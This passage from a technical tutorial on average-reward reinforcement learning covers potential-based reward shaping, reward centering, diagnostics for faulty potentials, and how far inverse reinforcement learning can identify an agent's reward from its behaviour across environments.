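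Good advice can therefore make a worse policy optimal. In the two-loop example with a reward of 3 at B, going right has a gain of 1.5 and going left has a gain of 1. To recommend going right, we set Φ(H, right) = 2 and all other potentials to 0. Every arrival at H now adds 2 to the reward, and going right subtracts 2. The right-hand loop still totals 3, but the left-hand loop totals 2 + 2 = 4, so the gain of left rises to 2 and left becomes optimal in the shaped problem.

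Jiang and colleagues avoid this by learning Q* − Φ, the original optimal values minus the potential, instead of solving the shaped problem. They prove that these values satisfy a modified optimality equation in which the next action maximises value plus potential. The proof subtracts Φ(s, a) from both sides of the original equation. The agent learns an estimate Q̂ of these values and chooses the action with the highest Q̂(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

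| Action at H | Original value Q* | Potential Φ | Learned value Q̂ | Q̂ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1.75 | 0 | −1.75 | −1.75 |
| Right | −0.75 | 2 | −2.75 | −0.75 |

An agent that looked only at Q̂ would go left. Adding the potential back restores the original order. Jiang and colleagues call the solution unique, but adding the same constant to all the values gives another solution. The constant doesn't affect the choice of action.

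The bonus contains a*(s′), which the agent doesn't know in advance, so Jiang and colleagues substitute the action that currently has the highest Q̂ + Φ in the next state. The algebra for state potentials then works again, and a table-based learner that also chooses its actions by Q̂ + Φ is doing ordinary R-learning from the initial values Φ(s, a). In practice, this means an action-dependent potential can favour an action from the first step, whereas a state potential starts all the actions in a state equal and the agent has to try them before it prefers one.

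### From a written rule to a potential

To choose a potential's values by hand, a designer needs some knowledge of how large the rewards are. Jiang and colleagues instead start from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Their main example is a cleaning robot that gets a reward for finding trash. Trash tends to appear near people, so the designer's rule is "always keep the human visible".

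The construction has three steps.

1. Translate the rule into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the sequence of events and leaves its accepting states as soon as the sequence breaks the rule. Combine the automaton's state with the state of the task.
2. Find the "winning region", the set of state-action pairs from which the agent can still be certain of never breaking the rule. A pair can fall outside this region before anything has gone wrong, for example if the human might step into a room where the robot could no longer see them.
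3. Give every pair in the region the same potential C, and every other pair a lower one.

The second step needs only the list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. In the cleaning example, C is 1, and the potential of a state outside the region is minus its distance to the region.

Whether a state-action pair is in the region may depend on the automaton's memory of earlier events. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend rules that one can check in each state separately, such as "always stay in the kitchen", so that the potential depends only on the current state and action.

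### Good and bad advice

Jiang and colleagues compared shaping with plain R-learning and with shielding, a method that blocks every action the rule disfavours. They averaged the sweeping and grid results over 100 runs. In each task they tested advice that suited the environment and advice that didn't.

In the sweeping task, a robot moves up to three cells per step through rooms and a corridor, and cells become dirty at random. All three methods use neural networks. Most runs lasted 10,000 steps, but those in which trash appeared only near the human lasted 100,000 because rewards were much rarer.

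In the cart-pole task, a cart has to balance a pole. The usual end of the episode was removed, so the agent has to swing the pole back up after a fall. It earns 1 per step while the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole is within 12 degrees of upright. The advice was to keep the cart in the scoring range, given either correctly as 2.4 units or incorrectly as 2 units.

The third task is a 6×6 grid. Reaching a green cell gives a reward of 100 and moves the agent to a random cell. The advice was to move only down or right, which works until a wall blocks the way.

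| Task | Result with suitable advice | Result with unsuitable advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping, "stay in the kitchen" | Shielding was best from the start, shaping soon caught up, and both learned much faster than R-learning | With dirt in the corridor too, shielding never found it, while shaping learned to sweep there |
| Sweeping, "keep the human visible" | Shielding was best, since the other methods lost sight of the human while exploring | With dirt in the corridor too, shielding kept following the human, while shaping learned to do better and led R-learning at first |
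| Cart-pole, "stay in range" | Shaping and shielding both did far better than R-learning, which mostly failed | Shielding restricted the cart too much and earned less than shaping |
| Grid, "down or right" | Shielding was best | Shielding missed the highest average, while shaping still beat R-learning |

Shielding always enforces the rule, so it was bound to fail where the best policy breaks the rule. The comparison with plain R-learning is more informative. Shaping helped even when the advice was partly wrong, but the bad advice in these tests was only mildly bad. Jiang and colleagues leave deliberately misleading advice to future work.

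In the grid, a simple state potential, the negative of the distance to the green cell, performed about as well as the potential from the logical rule. A designer who already has a sensible distance measure may not need the more elaborate construction or its correction.

### How much shaping can lower a regret bound

Experiments can't show how much a potential could help in general. Dai and Walter partly answer this question for UCRL2, an algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer. UCRL2 keeps confidence intervals for the unknown rewards and transitions, and follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable model within those intervals. Its regret after T steps is T times the best gain, minus the reward it has collected.

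Earlier bounds on this regret grow with the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between. The diameter does not depend on rewards, so shaping cannot change it. Dai and Walter replace it with the maximum expected hitting cost, κ. Let r_max be the highest reward the algorithm allows for. Each step on the way from s to s′ costs r_max minus the reward received, and the hitting cost from s to s′ is the smallest expected total that any policy can achieve. κ is the highest hitting cost over all pairs of states, and it is never more than r_max times the diameter.

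The cost enters the bound because an agent in s could always travel to s′ and continue optimally from there. It would lose at most the travelling cost, so the optimistic values of two states never differ by more than κ. With n states, m actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is then at most

34 × max{1, κ} × n × √(m T log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ.

Undiscounted shaping changes the cost of getting from s to s′ by Φ(s) − Φ(s′), so a potential that lowers this cost raises the cost of returning by the same amount. Dai and Walter prove that shaping can at most halve or double κ. Let s and s′ be the pair with the highest original cost, κ. The costs of going from s to s′ and back add up to at least κ, because neither is negative, and shaping doesn't change their sum. After shaping, the higher of the two is at least half the sum, so the new κ is at least half the old one. Removing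 the potential is also shaping, so the same argument shows that κ can't more than double.

The theorem requires κ to be finite, the best gain to be below r_max, and the shaped rewards to stay between 0 and r_max. If the best gain equaled r_max, κ could be finite even though the agent never reaches s′, and the bonuses would not telescope to Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their example has two states. The agent earns 0.89 per step in the first and 0.90 in the second. In either state it can stay or try to switch, and each attempt to switch succeeds with probability 0.05. With r_max = 1, the expected cost of travelling from the first state to the second is 0.11 × 20 = 2.2, and the expected cost of returning is 0.10 × 20 = 2, so κ is 2.2. A potential of 0.1 at the second state makes both costs 2.1. The bound hardly changes, but the rewards become more informative. In the first state, trying to switch now earns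 an expected 0.895, against 0.89 for staying. In the second, staying earns 0.90, against an expected 0.895 for trying to switch.

The optimal bias, which is the ideal potential for a short-sighted agent, is less suitable here. It is 0.2 higher in the second state, which makes the two costs 2.0 and 2.2, so κ returns to its original value and the bound does not improve.

Dai and Walter caution that their theorem mainly concerns algorithms whose regret depends on κ, and that other learners might gain more from shaping. UCRL2 already seeks out uncertain states systematically, while an agent that explores by occasional random moves depends much more on rewards to guide it. Bahrpeyma cites a supporting analysis by Laud and DeJong, who measure the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. They show that when shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size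 of a critical region instead of the whole problem.

### Keeping rewards in range

The two-state example also shows why the reward range matters. With a potential of 0.2, the reward for a successful switch out of the first state is 0.89 + 0.2 = 1.09, above the limit of 1. If the designer raises r_max to 1.1 to allow this, each of the 20 expected steps of a journey adds another 0.1 to κ, which rises from 2.2 to 4.2. Dai and Walter note that someone who picks a potential without knowing the original rewards may break the limit without noticing.

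Clipping the rewards is worse, because it can change the optimal policy. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, mention that programs for Atari games usually replace each reward by its sign, −1, 0 or 1. Suppose we do this in the original two-loop example after shaping with Φ(B) = 3. The rewards on the right-hand loop change from 3 and −1 to 1 and −1, and those on the left-hand loop change from 2 and 0 to 1 and 0. The left loop now has a gain of 0.5 and the right loop a gain of 0, whereas clipping the unshaped rewards would have given both loops the same gain. Dividing all the shaped rewards by the same positive number does not change which policies are optimal.

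### Recent evidence on which potentials help

Experiments from 2026 mostly use discounted or episodic tasks, and Bahrpeyma's August 2026 table of formal guarantees for shaping has no entry for average reward. The experimental results still provide some evidence about what makes a potential useful, since an average-reward agent also has to learn which actions lead to reward.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* tests shaping on agents that see only a small area around them and must cross a grid with a line of lava. The agents are trained with PPO, which adjusts a policy's parameters directly. They learned faster with a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles than with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance made no clear difference to learning speed, and agents using it died in the lava more than twice as often early in training. When the bonus rewarded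 progress but did not penalize moving back, none of the 20 runs learned the task.

The deaths occur partly because the task is split into episodes. The potential is negative before the end of an episode and zero at the end, so stepping into lava halfway along gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. In a continuing version where lava sends the agent back to the start, the same potential would give that step a shaping reward of about −0.5.

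Shaping may not help even with the ideal potential. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tests undiscounted shaping in a trading game with a known solution, using the optimal value as the potential. The mean payoff was 1.57 higher over five PPO runs with shaping than over five without, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.00 to 8.14. Shaping also made the rewards about 75% more variable from step to step, which may have offset some of the benefit.

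Automatically generated potentials also need testing. *RECREG* (2026) combines shaping with a shield against unsafe actions. One automatic potential slightly destabilised learning and led to a suboptimal policy. With a different learning algorithm, the same kind of potential led the agent to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A potential based on repeated cycles improved learning in both cases.

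### Centering the rewards

The simplest useful change to the rewards of a continuing task is to shift them all by a constant. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) subtract an estimate of the average reward from every reward. R-learning and many other average-reward algorithms already subtract such an estimate, ρ, so the method mainly helps people who want a high average reward but use a discounted algorithm.

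The discounted value of every state includes the same large term, g/(1 − γ). Without centering, the learner has to estimate this term separately for each state, and small errors in it can hide the differences in value that matter. In a three-state loop that gives a reward of 3 once per round, the values at γ = 0.99 are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centering, they are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

An agent learning about the policy it is following can estimate the average reward with a running average of its rewards. If it is learning about a different policy, the running average converges to the wrong number, so Naik and colleagues instead update the estimate with the learning error, as R-learning does.

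In one test, a Q-learning agent managed a queue by accepting or rejecting jobs with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8. At γ = 0.999, the learned values averaged about 1434 without centering and 0.51 with centering. Without centering, performance got worse as γ approached one, and adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all the rewards changed how fast the agent learned. Neither problem appeared with centering.

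Wan and colleagues repeated the comparison with four deep-learning algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks. Adding 100 to every reward ruined almost all the uncentered learners, and some did worse than choosing actions at random. Centering removed this effect. With the original rewards, centering improved performance by an average of 9% for PPO to 158% for SAC. SAC's average comes almost entirely from one swimming task, and its median improvement was only about 3%. Large discount factors still hurt performance on these harder tasks, though much less than before.

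Like any constant shift, centering can change which policies are optimal in episodic tasks. In Naik and colleagues' grid example, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, and centering makes every reward 0.

### Symptoms of a wrong potential

A program should record the original and the shaped reward separately, because several mistakes show up in the comparison.

- **The averages differ.** With a state potential, the two averages over T steps differ by exactly [Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)]/T. If the potential ranges over 50 units, the difference after 10,000 steps is at most 0.005. A larger one suggests that the program clips rewards, includes a discount factor, or omits the bonus when it moves the agent back to a start state.
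- **The agent goes round in circles.** The bonuses around some loop may not add up to zero, as in the bicycle example. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions a soccer player that keeps touching the ball for its bonus.
- **The shaped reward rises while the original reward stays flat.** Early in training this can simply mean that the agent is climbing towards states with high potential. If it continues, the bonus is paying for something other than the task.
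- **An action-dependent potential produces a poor policy.** The program may be choosing actions by Q̂ alone. The averages are less useful here, because they can differ whenever the agent explores.
- **Learning is slower than without shaping.** The potential may be misleading even though the code is correct. Reversing the sign of Φ, for example, still gives valid shaping and passes the first two checks. Only a comparison with unshaped runs, over several random seeds, will reveal it.

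For the final test, the designer should switch off exploration and shaping and run the policy long enough to measure its average under the original reward. If several policies tie on that average and the bias matters, the designer can choose between them using the two-stage procedure described earlier.

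## Inferring rewards from an agent that maximises average reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and tries to work out its reward function. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traces two motives for this to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell: modelling how people and animals learn, and obtaining a reward function for training an artificial agent. Economists study the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that their standard model is equivalent to a common one in machine learning.

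An observer who only wants to copy the agent doesn't need its reward function. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that predicting what the agent will do in a changed environment requires the specific reward it faces. Two rewards that explain the present behaviour equally well can lead to different predictions in a new environment, so the observer has to know the whole class of rewards that fit.

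### What one optimal policy reveals

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal under every criterion, so it fits any single policy. How many other rewards fit depends on what the agent maximises.

Suppose the observer of the two-loop example knows none of the four rewards and sees the agent always go left. If the agent cares only about gain, the left-hand loop's total must be at least as high as the right-hand loop's. If the agent is bias-optimal and the totals are equal, the reward for going left must also be at least as high as the reward for going right, because the bias at H is half the difference between a loop's first reward and the gain. Blackwell optimality gives the same condition in this example.

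| Left | A | Right | B | Fits a gain-optimal agent | Fits a bias-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | No | No |

The second row shows that the gain criterion allows a wider set of rewards. The extra rewards all make the two loops exactly equal, so they are a very small part of the possibilities. The difference is much larger for choices the agent makes only before it settles into a loop. In the version with the start state S, where two actions lead to H, seeing the agent take the first action reveals nothing if the agent cares only about gain. If the agent is bias-optimal, the first action's reward must be at least as high as the second's, which excludes half of the possibilities.

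Assuming that the agent is Blackwell-optimal can narrow the set of possible rewards further. Suppose an agent two steps from the end of an episode passes up an immediate reward of 1 and collects a reward at the next step instead. If the later reward were exactly 1, the agent could be bias-optimal but not Blackwell-optimal, because a Blackwell-optimal agent would have taken the immediate reward.

For the gain, the one-policy optimality test from earlier describes all the rewards that fit, provided the best gain is the same from every start state. The observer can choose any number g and any function h, set

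r(s, a) = g + h(s) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′),

and then subtract any non-negative amount at each state-action pair that does not recur under the observed policy.

Knowing every optimal policy, rather than just one, lets an observer rule out more reward functions. With the original rewards, a gain-optimal agent is indifferent between the loops, so an observer who knows all its optimal policies can infer that the loops' total rewards are equal, but cannot rule out the zero reward. A bias-optimal agent strictly prefers left, so knowing all its optimal policies does rule out the zero reward. But an observer who only sees an agent go left every time cannot tell whether it prefers left or is indifferent.

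### A demonstrator that randomises

A deterministic agent reveals which action it prefers but not by how much. Many methods therefore assume that the demonstrator randomises and chooses better actions more often. An entropy-regularised agent maximises the long-run average of

r(s, a) − log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The second term rewards unpredictability, since its expected value in each state is the entropy of the agent's choice there. A number called the temperature multiplies this term, and here it is one.

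In each state, the agent weighs the value of each action, x(a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′), against the entropy bonus. The probabilities that maximise the expected value of x(a) − log π(a | s) are proportional to exp x(a), and the maximum is log Σ exp x(a). The average-reward optimality equation therefore becomes the soft optimality equation:

g + h(s) = log Σ exp{ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) },

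where the outer sum runs over actions. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* develops the average-reward version, after several authors had derived discounted and episodic ones.

The optimal policy is π(a | s) = exp{ x(a) − g − h(s) }. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + g + h(s) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′).

The observer can estimate π and the transition probabilities, but not g or h. Any choice of g and h gives a reward that fits the observed behaviour. Substituting the formula into the soft optimality equation turns the right-hand side into the logarithm of Σ π(a | s) exp{g + h(s)}, which equals the left-hand side, g + h(s), because the probabilities sum to one. With Φ = −h, the unknown terms are a constant and an undiscounted shaping term. In a communicating problem, the behaviour therefore determines the reward up to these two changes.

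Doubling both the rewards and the temperature doesn't change the behaviour, so an observer who doesn't know the temperature can't recover the size of the rewards either. *EVAL* (2025) and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) present methods for finding optimal policies for this kind of objective, but with entropy measured relative to a reference policy. The formula then contains the logarithm of π divided by the reference policy's probability, instead of log π.

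In the two-loop example, adding up the formula around each loop cancels h and gives

(total of left loop) − (total of right loop) = log [π(left | H) / π(right | H)].

If the reward at B is 3, the right-hand loop is ahead by 1, so the agent goes right with probability e/(1 + e), about 73%. The observer can recover the difference of 1 from this frequency, but not the step at which either loop gives its reward.

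### The discounted result

For discounted reward, Cao and colleagues proved that the rewards that fit a policy at temperature one are

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state and becomes the agent's optimal value function. With n states and k actions in each, the reward has nk entries and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free. The average-reward class has the same size: n − 1 free numbers from the potential and one from the constant. Kang credits the equivalent result in economics to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

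*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) uses this result to show that discounted shaping is the only reward change that preserves a regularised agent's optimal policy. For expected rewards, this holds in a single known environment, whereas the converse proved by Ng, Harada and Russell ranges over all possible dynamics. The regularised result is stronger because the agent's action probabilities reveal how much the actions differ in value, not just which action is best.

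An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor infers the wrong class of rewards, for the same reason that a potential built for another discount factor can change the optimal policy. But log π(a | s) belongs to the class for every discount factor and for the average. With this reward, every state has the same value, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead. Cao and colleagues note that many methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. The reward log π reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, but it also predicts the same behaviour in any environment with the same states and actions, even if the actions have different effects there.

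### States the agent only passes through

The soft optimality equation holds in every state, including states that the agent leaves and never returns to. At S, if the two actions have rewards b₁ and b₂, the agent takes the first with odds of exp(b₁ − b₂) to 1. An observer who sees the agent take both actions equally often would conclude that the rewards are equal.

The agent visits S only once, so maximising the average does not require these odds, even with the entropy bonus. Applying the equation at S therefore assumes that the agent's choices also depend on the reward it receives before it settles into its long-run behaviour.

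Without that assumption, rewards outside the end components can take any value. In the earlier waiting room example, if the agent leaves for a place with a regularised gain of 1, the observer learns only that the reward for staying, r, is at most 1. Under the soft equation, the agent stays with probability exp(r − 1) at each step, so the observer could calculate r from how long the agent waits.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar ambiguity in the reward for regularised agents that act for a fixed number of steps. Two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by shaping and by arbitrary changes where the demonstrator never goes. If the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, including those it never reaches, the rewards can differ only by shaping. Every step counts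 in this setting, so a reward matters if the agent has any chance of collecting it. Under the average-reward objective, even a reward the agent is certain to collect can be changed freely, provided the agent eventually stops collecting it.

### Wu, Ke and Wu's algorithm

Earlier methods assumed that the demonstrator discounts and that the observer knows its discount factor. Wu, Ke and Wu (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, avoid both assumptions by using the average-reward objective. They look for a reward under which the demonstrator does as well as possible compared with an agent trained on that reward. Their algorithm, Inverse Policy Mirror Descent, repeats four steps:

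1. Collect states and actions with the current policy, and score them with the current reward estimate.
2. Estimate the value of each action relative to the average.
3. Move the policy towards actions with higher values, while keeping it random.
4. Adjust the reward function's parameters to raise the demonstrator's average reward relative to the current policy's.

The algorithm saves computation by updating the reward without first fully training the policy. Wu and colleagues prove that it needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of a stationary point, where small changes to the reward parameters no longer improve the fit. When a neural network represents the reward, a stationary point may not be the best fit. Finding a policy for one fixed reward takes on the order of 1/ε steps under favourable conditions.

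Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on five simulated robot tasks, averaging over five runs. It scored higher than two earlier methods, IQ-Learn and f-IRL, on four of them. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid robot, it scored 7379, against 3580 for f-IRL and 7137 for the demonstrator. On the remaining task it scored 4053, against 5460 for f-IRL. IQ-Learn scored only 661 on the humanoid task, but Wu and colleagues say they could not reproduce the competitive result its authors had reported.

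They also compared the inferred rewards with the true ones in a pendulum task and a lunar landing task, where their method had smaller errors than IQ-Learn with a discount factor of 0.99. They measured the error by its span, the difference between its highest and lowest values. The span ignores a constant shift but counts undiscounted shaping as an error, even though such shaping doesn't affect how well a reward explains an average-reward agent's behaviour. The comparison therefore partly measures which of many equally good explanations each algorithm happened to find.

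Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and they adopt the maximum-entropy principle to address this. The principle selects a policy but leaves the reward undetermined. Their theorems cover convergence and don't establish which rewards fit the behaviour. A shaping term averages to zero under both the demonstrator's policy and the learner's, so adding it doesn't change the quantity the algorithm minimises.

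They assume that every policy keeps visiting every state, so the question about transient states does not arise in their theory. The two-loop example violates this assumption because an agent that always goes left never returns to B. They leave unichain and multichain problems to future work.

### What a second environment can settle

Shaping depends on the transition probabilities, so watching the same agent under different dynamics can narrow the class of rewards that fit its behaviour. Suppose the true reward at B is 3 and the observer has seen the agent go right 73% of the time. The floor then becomes slippery, as in the earlier example, so going right leads to B with probability 2/3 and to A with probability 1/3. The rewards below all fit the first environment but give different predictions for the second.

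| Reward function | Left | A | Right | B | Predicted frequency of right on the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| Payment on the way to B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 73% |
| Larger payment at B, with a charge for going right | 2 | 0 | −3 | 6 | 27% |
| log π | −1.31 | 0 | −0.31 | 0 | 73% |

Slipping replaces the reward at B with the reward at A on a third of trips. If the observer now sees the agent go right half the time, the right-hand loop's lead has fallen from 1 to 0. The reward at B must therefore be 3 higher than the reward at A, which rules out every row except the first.

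Some ambiguity remains. Adding 5 to both rewards at H and subtracting 5 at A and B would not change the behaviour in either environment, because the agent visits H on every second step in both. Cao and colleagues use the same construction to show that part of the reward cannot be recovered in periodic problems. In a third environment, where going right sometimes leaves the agent at H, the agent would no longer visit H on exactly every second step, and adding this environment would determine the reward up to a constant.

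For two communicating environments with transition probabilities p and q, the general condition is as follows. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the equation

Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = c + Σ q(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) for every pair (s, a)

has no solution in which Φ varies between states. Such a solution would be a reward change that both environments hide.

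With n states and m state-action pairs, each environment supplies m − n numbers, and the observer needs m − 1. Two environments can therefore be enough only if m is at least 2n − 1. In the two-loop example, m = 4 and n = 3, so the observer needs at least three environments.

Cao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the discounted case, in which two agents that share a reward function may differ in their dynamics or discount factors. An average-reward agent has no discount factor to vary. They also warn that the inferred reward is unstable if the two environments are too similar. With a slip probability of 1% instead of 1/3, the observer would divide the change in log odds by 0.01, which multiplies any estimation error by 100.

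An experimenter who can add known rewards can infer the agent's reward more directly. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider an unknown reward that depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1. In each state, the agent can stay forever or move to a reference state with zero reward and stay there. The experimenter adds a known amount to the reward in each state and sees whether the agent stays, which shows whether the sum is positive or negative. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values in every state at once, so seven are enough to determine the rewards to within 0.01. The proof is for a discounting agent, but the method also works for a gain-optimal one, since both compare two constant rewards.

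Full identification of the reward may not be necessary. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that observing enough environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees transfer without it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects the dynamics under which to observe an entropy-regularised expert so that the inferred reward will work across a set of dynamics.

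### Using an inferred reward

For a communicating problem, an observer can proceed as follows.

1. **State the assumed criterion.** This includes the discount factor, if any, whether the agent randomises, the temperature, and whether its choices in passing carry information.
2. **Estimate the policy and the transition probabilities.** Rare actions need particular care, because changing an estimated probability from 1 in 1000 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the inferred reward by 2.3.
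3. **Report the whole class.** For a regularised average-reward agent, this is log π(a | s) plus any constant and any undiscounted shaping. For a deterministic gain-optimal agent, it is the much larger set described above, which includes the zero reward.
4. **Use the result only for questions on which the whole class agrees.** In the original environment, all the rewards in the regularised agent's class give the same difference in gain between any two policies. They disagree about biases and discounted values, and about whether the agent earns its reward at B or on the way there.

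The difference in gain between two policies in a new environment depends on the difference between their stationary occupancies. All rewards in the class give the same difference in gain exactly when the difference in occupancies satisfies the flow constraints of the original environment. On the slippery floor, always going right puts a weight of 1/2 on that action and 1/3 on B, while always going left puts none on either. In the original environment, an action with weight 1/2 would send a flow of 1/2 into B, but only 1/3 flows out. This violates the constraints, so the observer can't tell from the original behaviour which policy has the higher gain on the slippery floor.

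When rewards in the class lead to different predictions, the observer needs either another environment or an extra assumption. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. For example, a study of when to replace bus engines includes the cost of a new engine in its model. Kang calls this assumption a normalisation because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. The assumption still affects predictions under new dynamics. Setting the rewards at A and B to zero in the two-loop example would exclude the true reward and leave the second and fourth rows of the table above. Both predict that the agent goes right 73% of the time on the slippery floor instead of 50%.
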